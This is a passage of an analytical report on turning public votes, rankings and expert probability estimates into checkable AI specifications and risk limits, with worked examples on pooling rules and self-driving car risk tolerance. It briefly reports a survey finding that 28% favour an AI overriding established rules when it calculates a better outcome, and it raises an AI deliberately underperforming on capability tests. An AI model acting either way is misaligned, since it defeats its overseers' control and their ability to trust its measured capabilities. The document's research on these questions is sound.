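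In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic later replaced the list of separate principles with a long text that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic staff wrote the text, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* doesn't describe a public vote like the one in 2023. A long text can include reasons and exceptions that a one-line principle can't, but it would be much harder to have 1,000 people vote on it statement by statement.

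### OpenAI's study of ranked responses

OpenAI asked for judgements on examples instead of rules. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. It consists of ordinary prose with sample conversations, so it is not a formal specification, although OpenAI calls it a "formal framework". The study in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their judgements in their own language.

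The participants never saw the Model Spec. OpenAI's researchers chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and prepared four responses to each. A model wrote three of these to represent a realistic range of opinion, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave reasons. They also scored prewritten criteria for a good response and wrote some of their own. The people who chose the prompts were the drafters at this stage, because participants could give views only on the subjects the prompts raised.

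Somebody then has to infer a rule from people's verdicts, as with the cases that organisers might put to an assembly. Most of the drafting took place at this step.

To find where the public and the Model Spec differed, OpenAI first built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses according to the Spec. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, it agreed with people about 80% of the time. OpenAI's mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests that this figure counts pairs of responses, in which case random guessing would score 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

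### Why the 80% depends on the ranker

The figure compares people's preferences with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Suppose a user asks for an essay defending a conspiracy theory. One ranker may apply the rule only to political opinions and rank a refusal first, while another may count the theory as an opinion and rank the essay first. If most participants prefer the essay, the same preferences will appear to conflict with the Spec under the first ranking and agree with it under the second.

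The ranker may also agree with participants partly because it had already learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI says this training probably affects how the ranker interprets the Spec. A simple control would be to have the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If it still agreed with people about 80% of the time, the original result would provide very little information about the Spec.

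Other measurements of this kind have the same weakness. *SpecEval* (2025) audits 16 models from six developers, using a judge model to score how well responses follow a developer's published rules. Its main measure uses the developer's own model both to write the responses and to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79%. But a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it the same way in both roles and score its own response highly. The audit also includes results with other judges, which better show how much the scores depend on the judge.

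### Two ways of proposing a rule

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the gaps into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked at prompts where people and the ranker disagreed, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested each change by giving the ranker the new text. Proposals were kept if they brought the ranker closer to the participants. One version gave the model large batches of conversations and another gave it one conversation at a time, and their proposals overlapped a lot.

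The selection depends on the ranker, so the winning text is the one that this particular model interprets as participants would like. The same text might have little effect on another model or a human.

In the other method, a researcher read the rankings and reasons and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' own explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. This method caught things that the automated one missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything when there are many participants, which is OpenAI's main reason for wanting the automated version.

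OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals internally and decided on them, while the research team revised the wording. Reviewers weighed public preferences against safety policy, planned product changes, and dangers that no single conversation could reveal, such as mass manipulation. Rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users and developers can't override, were the least likely to change.

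### What OpenAI adopted and refused

The best-documented change concerns political persuasion. In the April edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a politician or party, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) allowed political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its subject, under the same condition. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, lists this change among those that came from public input.

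The new wording is somewhat clearer, because whether content is permitted now depends on its audience. But both editions use the same example of permitted content, a speech in favour of a candidate, and "broad" is undefined. It is unclear, for example, whether all voters over 60 in a large country are a broad audience.

OpenAI turned down or postponed the more substantial requests. According to OwnYourAI, many participants wanted the model to help more with political content for specific audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but wanted more research and better safeguards first. The October edition still restricts both kinds of content.

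That edition also has new text on indirect expressions of suicidal intent, which fits what the researcher had inferred from participants. It could equally have come from OpenAI's other work on mental health, and the changes to a document with so many contributors are hard to trace. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source among several, next to internal problems, new policies and new products. (The company's control over this process is a large subject of its own.)

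The refusals may have been right. A letter that is harmless when one person writes it can be dangerous when a campaign sends a million versions, and the study was bad at revealing that kind of harm because participants judged one conversation at a time. But this also means the reviewers had no public judgement on the deciding question of how much risk of manipulation is acceptable in return for more freedom.

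OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, so its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". It says the only way to know would be to ask people about each change and its effects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* briefly describes earlier pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour, so asking the public about rules was feasible.

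### Leaving the rules to experts

A participant may also rank a response highly because of a mistaken belief about what it will do. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants a chatbot to keep a user alive through a health crisis. She ranks responses by how well she thinks they will do this, but she has no medical training and may well be wrong. Her ranking combines a goal she has every right to a say in with a prediction that a doctor would make better. Two people who share the goal but make different predictions will appear to disagree about values.

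The proposed remedy is for the public to set objectives and for experts to then write the rules of behaviour they expect to achieve them. Objectives are outcomes to bring about or avoid and values to respect along the way. Ovadya also leads the ARIA-funded project on deliberative specifications, so that project may take a similar approach.

Konya and colleagues tried it on chatbot conversations about mental health, which they divided into three categories by the degree of risk to the user. The steps were as follows:

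1. About 300 members of the US public discussed the subject on an online platform, Remesh, and proposed more than 1,000 statements. Around ten people voted on each one, and software predicted the missing votes.
2. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had support in every demographic group.
3. Seven mental health experts improved the wording in a workshop.
4. About 300 members of the public voted on the experts' version. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group.
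5. GPT-4 and the experts drafted rules, and the experts refined them and rated how far each rule would help or hinder each objective.

The vote in step 4 came after both the model and the experts had changed the text, so the public approved the wording that went forward. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put the edited wording to a public vote. The final sets of objectives had between 96% and 98% support overall, and at least 92% in every demographic group. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, 76% of the public supported a policy for mental health conversations that mixed goals with methods.

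Konya and colleagues suspect that separating goals from predictions explains the difference. They are probably partly right, but the objectives include "The user avoids impulsive actions" and "The user feels validated and reassured", and Sunstein's argument about abstract agreement applies to these as much as to "Swiss values". Near-unanimous support for such a sentence is weak evidence of agreement on how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress. The participants were also far more positive about AI than the country was, with 19% more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in a national survey.

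The rules are much more concrete. One forbids telling users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms, and suggests pointing out that results vary. A text search could very nearly check this, so it is more exact than anything in the public constitution or the political passage of the Model Spec. But the experts' ratings were modest, averaging 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score for each rule and objective was the share of experts who thought the rule would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, so either many experts expected no effect or they disagreed with each other.

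GPT-4o grades how well a response follows each rule, and the final score is the average of these grades, weighted by the experts' ratings. On 65 test responses, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' own judgements of whether a response served the objectives. A plain average reached 0.83, so the weights added almost nothing. The high correlation is good evidence that the rules reflect what these experts think, but it would take a study of real users to find out whether the responses reassure people or prevent impulsive actions.

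The division is also less clean than it looks, for the reason Rudner and Douglas gave. One rule bars the chatbot from offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as leaving a partner. Experts rated it as a way of preventing impulsive actions, but it also involves a judgement about when to respect a person's choices and when to interfere, and the public never voted on the rules. In the grid case, this design would let residents decide that no ventilator user should come to harm and leave the four-hour figure to engineers and doctors. It would still need a way to ask residents how small the remaining risk has to be.

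### From public input to tests

The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from training rules towards tests. *Democracy and AI*, a review of the project's work in 2025, reports six rounds of Global Dialogues, online deliberations with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. In response to one of the questions about authority, 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules if it calculates a better outcome. A drafter could do little with this result, because each respondent could have meant something different by "better".

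A second tool, Weval, turns public priorities and expert knowledge into evaluations, which are sets of prompts with criteria for judging a model's responses. For an evaluation of political bias, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives deliberated on what counts as bias. Their deliberation produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. In other subjects, professionals supply the standard. In India, for example, 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions for a three-language test on maternal and reproductive health.

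Anyone with access to a model can test it and publish the result, whereas a rule has no effect until a company adopts it. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that its evaluations influenced how AI labs tuned and released models, though it does not name a particular change. For writing specifications, an evaluation is more exact than a principle because each criterion applies to a definite prompt. But good results on 400 prompts do not guarantee a good result on another, and a verifier is supposed to cover every situation in the world model. Someone or something also has to decide whether a response meets a criterion. When a language model does this, the same problem arises as with OpenAI's ranker, and the Collective Intelligence Project has itself warned that such judges are unreliable.

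### What the translation lost

Public input always shrinks on its way to a rule. In the two company projects and Chain of Alignment, these are the main things that dropped out:

- **Minority statements.** The public constitution has nothing on whether the common good should come before individual liberty. Participants voted on a statement for each side, and neither had enough support in both groups, so the model received no guidance on a question that people evidently cared about. OpenAI worked only with preferences that the crowd shared and left the disagreements to later research. Chain of Alignment also kept only what nearly everyone supported.
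- **Reasons.** Votes on Polis come without any. OpenAI did collect reasons and used them to draft and check proposals, but a reader of the Model Spec can't tell which reasons lie behind a sentence. A follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, keeps more of them by publishing contested prompts together with explicit criteria for why people preferred a response. Scores based on these criteria also predicted rankings that had played no part in producing them.
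- **Strength of feeling.** An "agree" on Polis counts the same from someone who barely cares as from someone who cares a great deal, and all 75 principles had equal weight. A ranking shows which response a person prefers, but not by how much. In Chain of Alignment, participants did rank the objectives by importance. That ranking put the final list in order but had no effect on the score, which treats all objectives alike.
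- **Trade-offs.** Principle 31 of the public constitution asks for the most helpful response and principle 66 for the one that least encourages unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues say plainly that they left such conflicts to the model. OpenAI's participants judged erotica without having to consider the safety of children. The scoring formula in Chain of Alignment assumes that the effect of following one rule doesn't depend on the others.
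- **Exceptions.** Anthropic's own list from 2023 rules out medical advice, but adds in brackets that general questions about biology are fine. None of the 75 public principles has a bracket like that, because participants voted on short statements and had no way to write "except when". The rankings in OpenAI's study probably contain many exceptions, since people judged particular cases, but a drafter has to notice them. Chain of Alignment's experts wrote rules that begin with "always" and "never", and the public had no chance to say when they should give way.

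## Asking experts for probabilities and thresholds

The rules these projects produced contain no probabilities, but a guarantee usually needs two. The world model needs an estimate of how likely a harmful event is, and the specification needs a risk tolerance. Specialists' training gives them authority only over the estimate, which is a reason not to ask the same panel for both.

### Estimates and limits

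Suppose a grid engineer estimates that each household has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a long outage each year, and says this risk is acceptable. Outage records may eventually prove her estimate wrong, but they can't disprove her judgment that the risk is acceptable, because that depends on what people would give up for a more reliable supply.

The expert does know facts that are relevant to the limit, such as what it would cost to make outages ten times rarer, and she can give these as evidence to whoever sets it. But a question like "Is this grid safe enough?" is a problem because a "yes" combines an estimate of the risk with a limit on it, and a drafter can't separate the two afterwards.

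### Three elicitation procedures

If specialists simply meet and agree on a number, the most senior or most confident person may decide it. The Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, tries to prevent this with anonymity and repeated rounds:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
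3. Each expert answers again, and may keep or change the first answer.
4. The organisers repeat this for a planned number of rounds and report the final answers.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a conversation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose it for their work on AI. It runs as follows:

1. **Investigate:** each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
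2. **Discuss:** the experts compare their answers and question each other's reasons.
3. **Estimate:** each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the second set of answers.

Both procedures can clear up misunderstandings, but neither checks whether an expert is any good at estimating. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he published in 1991, does this with test questions:

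1. Analysts write test questions whose answers they know and the experts don't, such as how many long outages a neighbouring region had last year.
2. For every question, each expert gives a median and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.
3. The analysts score each expert's calibration and informativeness.
4. They turn the scores into weights and take the weighted average of the experts' answers to the real questions.

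An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth falls into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares $p_1$ to $p_4$, and call the shares that actually occur over $N$ test questions $s_1$ to $s_4$. The calibration score of expert $e$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

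$$C(e) = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the sum measures the mismatch between the two sets of shares. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distribution $f_{e,q}$ for each question $q$ is, compared with a flat distribution $g_q$ over all plausible answers:

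$$K(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\int f_{e,q}(x)\,\ln\frac{f_{e,q}(x)}{g_q(x)}\,dx$$

The weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the total for all experts so that the weights add up to 1. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off $\alpha$ get no weight:

$$w_e = \frac{\mathbf{1}[C(e)\ge\alpha]\,C(e)\,K(e)}{\sum_j \mathbf{1}[C(j)\ge\alpha]\,C(j)\,K(j)}$$

Suppose an expert answers ten test questions, and the true answers fall in her four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. Her calibration score is 0.68. A colleague's counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, so four of the ten true answers lie outside his 90% ranges, and his score is 0.10. If their information scores are equal, she gets nearly seven times his weight. Narrower ranges would raise his information score but probably lower his calibration score further, so he can't easily use them to make up the difference.

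### Three experts and one limit

Organisers still have to choose how to pool the answers, and this choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of a harm at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and the limit is 0.001. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001}{3} \approx 0.0034$$

and the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.01 \times 0.0001 \times 0.000001} = 0.0001$$

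The system therefore fails under one rule and passes under the other. The table adds four more rules. The two rows with Cooke's weights use the calibration scores given above (0.68 and 0.10) and assume equal information scores and a cut-off below 0.10.

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0034 | failed |
| Geometric mean | 0.0001 | met |
| Median | 0.0001 | met |
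| Highest estimate | 0.01 | failed |
| Cooke's weights, if the expert who says 1 in 100 scores 0.10 and the others 0.68 | 0.0007 | met |
| Cooke's weights, if the expert who says 1 in 100 scores 0.68 and the others 0.10 | 0.0077 | failed |

The highest estimate makes up 99% of the arithmetic mean, so the mean barely changes if the most optimistic expert says one in a billion instead of one in a million. With the geometric mean, the same change would make the pooled risk ten times smaller, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero, whatever the other experts said.

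The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which. It also keeps sums consistent, so if two harms can't both happen, the pooled probability that either happens equals the sum of their pooled probabilities. The geometric mean makes sense if all three experts are giving noisy estimates of the same quantity, and each is as likely to be a hundred times too high as a hundred times too low. The closely related geometric mean of the odds has the advantage that, if all the experts learn the same new fact, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling.

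Neither argument settles the matter, and the two mistakes are not equally bad. If a wrongly approved system could kill people and a wrongly rejected one would only cost money, that is a reason to prefer a rule that gives more weight to high estimates. This is Rudner's point about evidence again, and an assembly could reasonably decide it. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the estimates, since afterwards it is easy to pick the rule that gives the answer one wanted. (Combining people's values is a different task, because there may be no true answer for the pooled result to approach.)

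### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues use elicited estimates to work out how much harm people could do with AI systems of a given ability. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
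3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, using incident reports and historical rates.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that indicates how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in thousands of simulated draws to get a distribution of yearly damage.

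All of these questions are about facts, and regulators or developers set the limit. The result has the form a checkable requirement needs, such as the probability that damage exceeds a certain sum within a year. In each simulated draw, the computer picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's estimates together. This gives every expert equal weight, and the average of the result is an arithmetic mean, so the system would fail on the estimates of the three experts above. It also preserves the full spread, which would show that two of the three put the risk below the limit.

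Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of these, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 specialists and nine agreed. The model has ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so a full set meant 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, in each of two rounds. (The team skipped quantities that were already at least 85% likely without AI.)

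The experts disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 1. Their disagreement about the open-ended quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. These results suggest that some experts were much less careful about their own uncertainty than others, though they don't show who was right.

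For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps only because five roles played by one model are less diverse than nine people.

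Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. That is sensible, but a verifier has to use an exact number. For now, the method is better at showing which quantity matters most and where experts disagree.

### Catastrophe as 272 experts understood it

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger Delphi study for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For most questions, experts rated only the risks in their own field, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. From the second round on, they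 saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers.

Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming "pragmatic" countermeasures, that estimate fell to 12%, but the estimates for all 24 risks were still at least 5%.

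The study's 95% interval for the figure of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, and a large panel makes it narrow even if the members disagree. If all 120 experts in that field answered, an interval of this width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. That is possible only if some experts answered above 50% while many others stayed far below the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement about severity was greatest over the probability of catastrophe, the figure that would matter most for a specification.

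The experts may have had different events in mind. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, global democratic collapse and several other outcomes. One expert may have been thinking mainly of money and another mainly of deaths. The scale also treats these outcomes as equally bad, a value judgement the organisers made when they wrote it. After a pilot, they raised the financial boundary from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A loss of $50 billion now fits no level. For a formal specification, organisers would have to ask about each harm separately.

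Saeri and colleagues also had experts rate who is responsible for dealing with each risk, a question more openly about values. Most pointed to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The team notes that more data could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, whereas disagreement over responsibility is largely normative. A majority view among AI experts is therefore evidence of what they think, but it doesn't settle who ought to be responsible.

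The probabilities may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events.

### Asking experts what is acceptable

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked mostly about values. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The experts judged how others should set limits and what should follow when a system exceeds one, but did not have to name a limit themselves.

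The experts supported having a threshold for unacceptable risk (a mean of 1.25) and different thresholds for different harms (1.22). They gave weaker support to each proposed basis for setting the thresholds. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, cost-benefit analysis 0.59, and the risks people accept in everyday life −0.02. Expert opinion came first by a small margin, but since experts gave the ratings, this is not strong evidence that it is the best basis.

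The experts' mean response was 0.00 on whether a risk threshold should work as a strict rule, so that a company may not deploy a system that exceeds it. This result matters most for formal specifications because a verifier applies that kind of rule. Schuett and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. The experts much preferred further scrutiny of a system that exceeds the threshold (1.49).

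Where the mean response was zero, the experts probably weren't split into two opposing camps. The most divisive statement in the survey, on thresholds for the computing power used in training, had a standard deviation of 0.97. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would give 2. Many experts had no firm view on such matters. When asked whether thresholds should be numerical at all, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed.

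They also wanted panels of governments, companies, researchers and affected people to set thresholds (1.08). They valued input from academic and research institutions (1.43) more than input from the public (0.66), and some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This is a good reason not to ask members of the public how likely a cyberattack is, but a poor reason to exclude them from deciding how much risk to accept. Measuring the public's risk tolerance requires different methods.

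*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) drew on discussion instead of ratings. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, held a roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop that December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. The recommendations are mainly about values, but they include factual advice on how to estimate risk. Participants did not necessarily endorse them, so they don't show how far the group agreed. The discussions did lead the team to expand the first draft, which had covered only malicious use, to include harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

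Raman and colleagues recommend that limits leave a margin of safety, though they don't draw explicit red lines. The margin is particularly important for models that anyone can download, since a developer can't withdraw those. They suggest, for example, a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, although checking this would require a scale for measuring ability.

They also offer two ways to compare an uncertain estimate with a limit. A developer can require that either the average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval be below the limit. With a limit of 0.001, an estimate with an average of 0.0005 and an upper end of 0.002 passes the first test and fails the second. Raman and colleagues advise collecting a larger sample when the interval overlaps the limit. This works for experiments, but the Delphi study shows why it can mislead with expert opinion. A larger panel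 narrows the interval around the average without bringing the experts closer to agreement.

### Calibration without past frequencies

Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they learn every day whether they were right. Experts estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened don't get that kind of feedback. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 90% chance under the first estimate and a 99.9% chance under the second, so those ten years would provide almost no evidence about which expert was right.

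Cooke's test questions only partly solve this. Experts can answer questions about past ransomware attacks, and their scores will show who gives ranges that are too narrow. But someone who is well calibrated on ordinary attacks may still be badly wrong about an AI system unlike any before it. Agreement between experts doesn't help much either, since they have read the same papers and may share the same mistake. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods that agree could both be wrong.

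Defenders of elicitation argue persuasively that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that the risk is low enough, and "low enough" is much harder to challenge than 1 in 10,000. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a "significant" increase in damage can hardly turn out false. If experts instead forecast a tenfold increase and yearly losses stay flat, someone can go back and find the estimate that was wrong. The team also plans to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, which would provide feedback without waiting for a disaster.

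Defenders of expert estimates can add that an unprecedented event usually consists of steps that have happened before. An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national grid may have no precedent, for example, but it could involve stealing passwords and moving through a network, and there are records of both. Experts can estimate the probability of each step, and a model can combine the estimates.

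This is the strongest part of the reply, but it depends on how the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose that in 1 of every 100 attempts, the attacker has a tool that gets through every step. Each step can still succeed 10% of the time overall, but the attack succeeds about once in 100 attempts, a thousand times more often.

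Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They note that their model leaves out a shared cause, the possibility that an AI system is more capable than its tests show, perhaps because it underperforms on purpose. They expect that this possibility would outweigh every other quantity in the model if it were included.

Elicitation is therefore worth doing even without past frequencies, but one pooled number is a weak basis for a pass or a fail, and a verifier may not need one. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to return a set of probability distributions. Each expert's estimates could supply one member of the set, and the system would have to meet the limit under all of them. This avoids having to choose between means, but it gives the most pessimistic expert a veto. Organisers would need to decide in advance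 when an estimate is too poorly supported to include.

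## Turning a tolerated level of risk into a limit that can be checked

A verifier needs an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with, but few of the people who will live with the risk have a number in mind. Their answer may depend on how organisers ask the question, so a drafter needs to know both the question and the answer.

### Four kinds of question

Organisers can ask about tolerance in at least four ways. For the invented grid, the questions might be:

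- a direct number: "What is the highest yearly chance of a deadly blackout that you would accept?"
- a choice between options: "Would you pay £20 more a year to cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000?"
- acceptance or refusal: "The chance is 1 in 10,000 a year. Do you accept that?"
- a comparison with a familiar risk: "Should the grid be as safe as flying?"

Asking people for a number gives the answer that is easiest to turn into a limit, but few people have any practice with small probabilities. Asking them to choose between two options is closer to a real decision because they must give something up, though each answer shows only which option a person prefers. Organisers can also describe a range of frequencies, ask people to accept or refuse each one, and look for the frequency that a given share of them accept. Comparisons are the easiest questions to answer, but the drafter still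 has to find the corresponding number.

Turning a tolerated level of risk into a limit that can be checked is manageable if the level is set by an exact comparison with other risks. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, describes a goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1983. The risk of death from reactor accidents should be at most 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. If those other risks kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million people a year.

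The level of risk people tolerate can also be estimated without asking them. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Starr argued that society had already found acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics would show what people tolerate. His best-known estimate was that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from risks that others impose on them.

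The weak point is the assumption that people approve of the risks they live with. *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested it by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to put numbers on the present risk, benefit and acceptable risk of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered present risks too high and did not reliably judge the riskier activities to be more beneficial. They did accept higher risks for greater benefits, so Starr was right that benefits matter. The sample was small and far from representative, but an AI system that nobody has used yet has no accident record to consult, so the remaining option is to ask people what risk they would accept.

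### How safe a self-driving car should be

Much of the best evidence on how much risk people tolerate from machines concerns self-driving cars. In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans moved a slider to show what percentage of the average driver's accidents a car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver from a ride-sharing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

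The median participant also believed that 66% of accidents would not happen if everyone drove as they did, and participants who rated their own driving higher required the car to be safer.

For the second study, with 896 people, Shariff and colleagues changed the scale so that an answer of 75 meant the car had to be safer than 75% of drivers. They suspected that many people had already understood the first scale this way. In the third study, which used the second scale with 1,925 participants, the average demand was 79 for a self-driving car and 68 for a human driver. On the first scale, 79 would mean that the car avoids 79% of accidents, which would make it nearly five times as safe as the average driver. A car that is safer than 79% of drivers may be much less safe than that, and how much less depends on how accident risk varies from driver to driver. A drafter who found only "79" in a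 report could easily write the wrong limit.

Shariff and colleagues also told half the people in the third study that most people overrate their own driving. These participants lowered their own ratings by 12 points and asked less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't measurably change. An assembly's organisers therefore can't assume that a good briefing would lower those demands.

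Delaying self-driving cars until they meet these demands could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. None of the three survey questions mentioned this tradeoff, so the answers are evidence of what people want for their own rides, but only weak evidence of which policy they would choose.

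### One survey, two limits

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, used acceptance and refusal with 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, then added 549 people in South Korea. The method had these steps:

1. Interviewers randomly assigned each person to questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars.
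2. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and answered "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".
3. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each frequency.
4. They read off the frequency that a given share would accept, and compared the two kinds of car.

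For deaths, the self-driving car had to be on average 5.5 times as safe as the human-driven one in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and for property damage (3.5 in both countries).

The same survey answers could lead a regulator to require that self-driving cars be about five times as safe as today's traffic, or to set a much stricter limit. Half of the South Korean respondents accepted no more than 2.2 deaths a year per million people from self-driving cars, while the country's roads were killing 85 per million. That limit is 38 times lower than the actual risk, and the equivalent limit for China is 376 times lower. The two approaches differ because respondents also found the risk from human drivers far too high, so a car five times as safe as present traffic would still pose more risk than they said they would accept. The stricter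 limit is lower than the looser one by a factor of about eight in South Korea and ninety in China.

Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of driving. Someone who answers "hard to accept" may therefore still live with the risk, as drivers do. The researchers didn't count this answer as acceptance, and the limit would be looser if they had. The participants made neither this choice nor the choice to set the limit at the frequency that half of the people accept.

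### When the benchmark is a phrase

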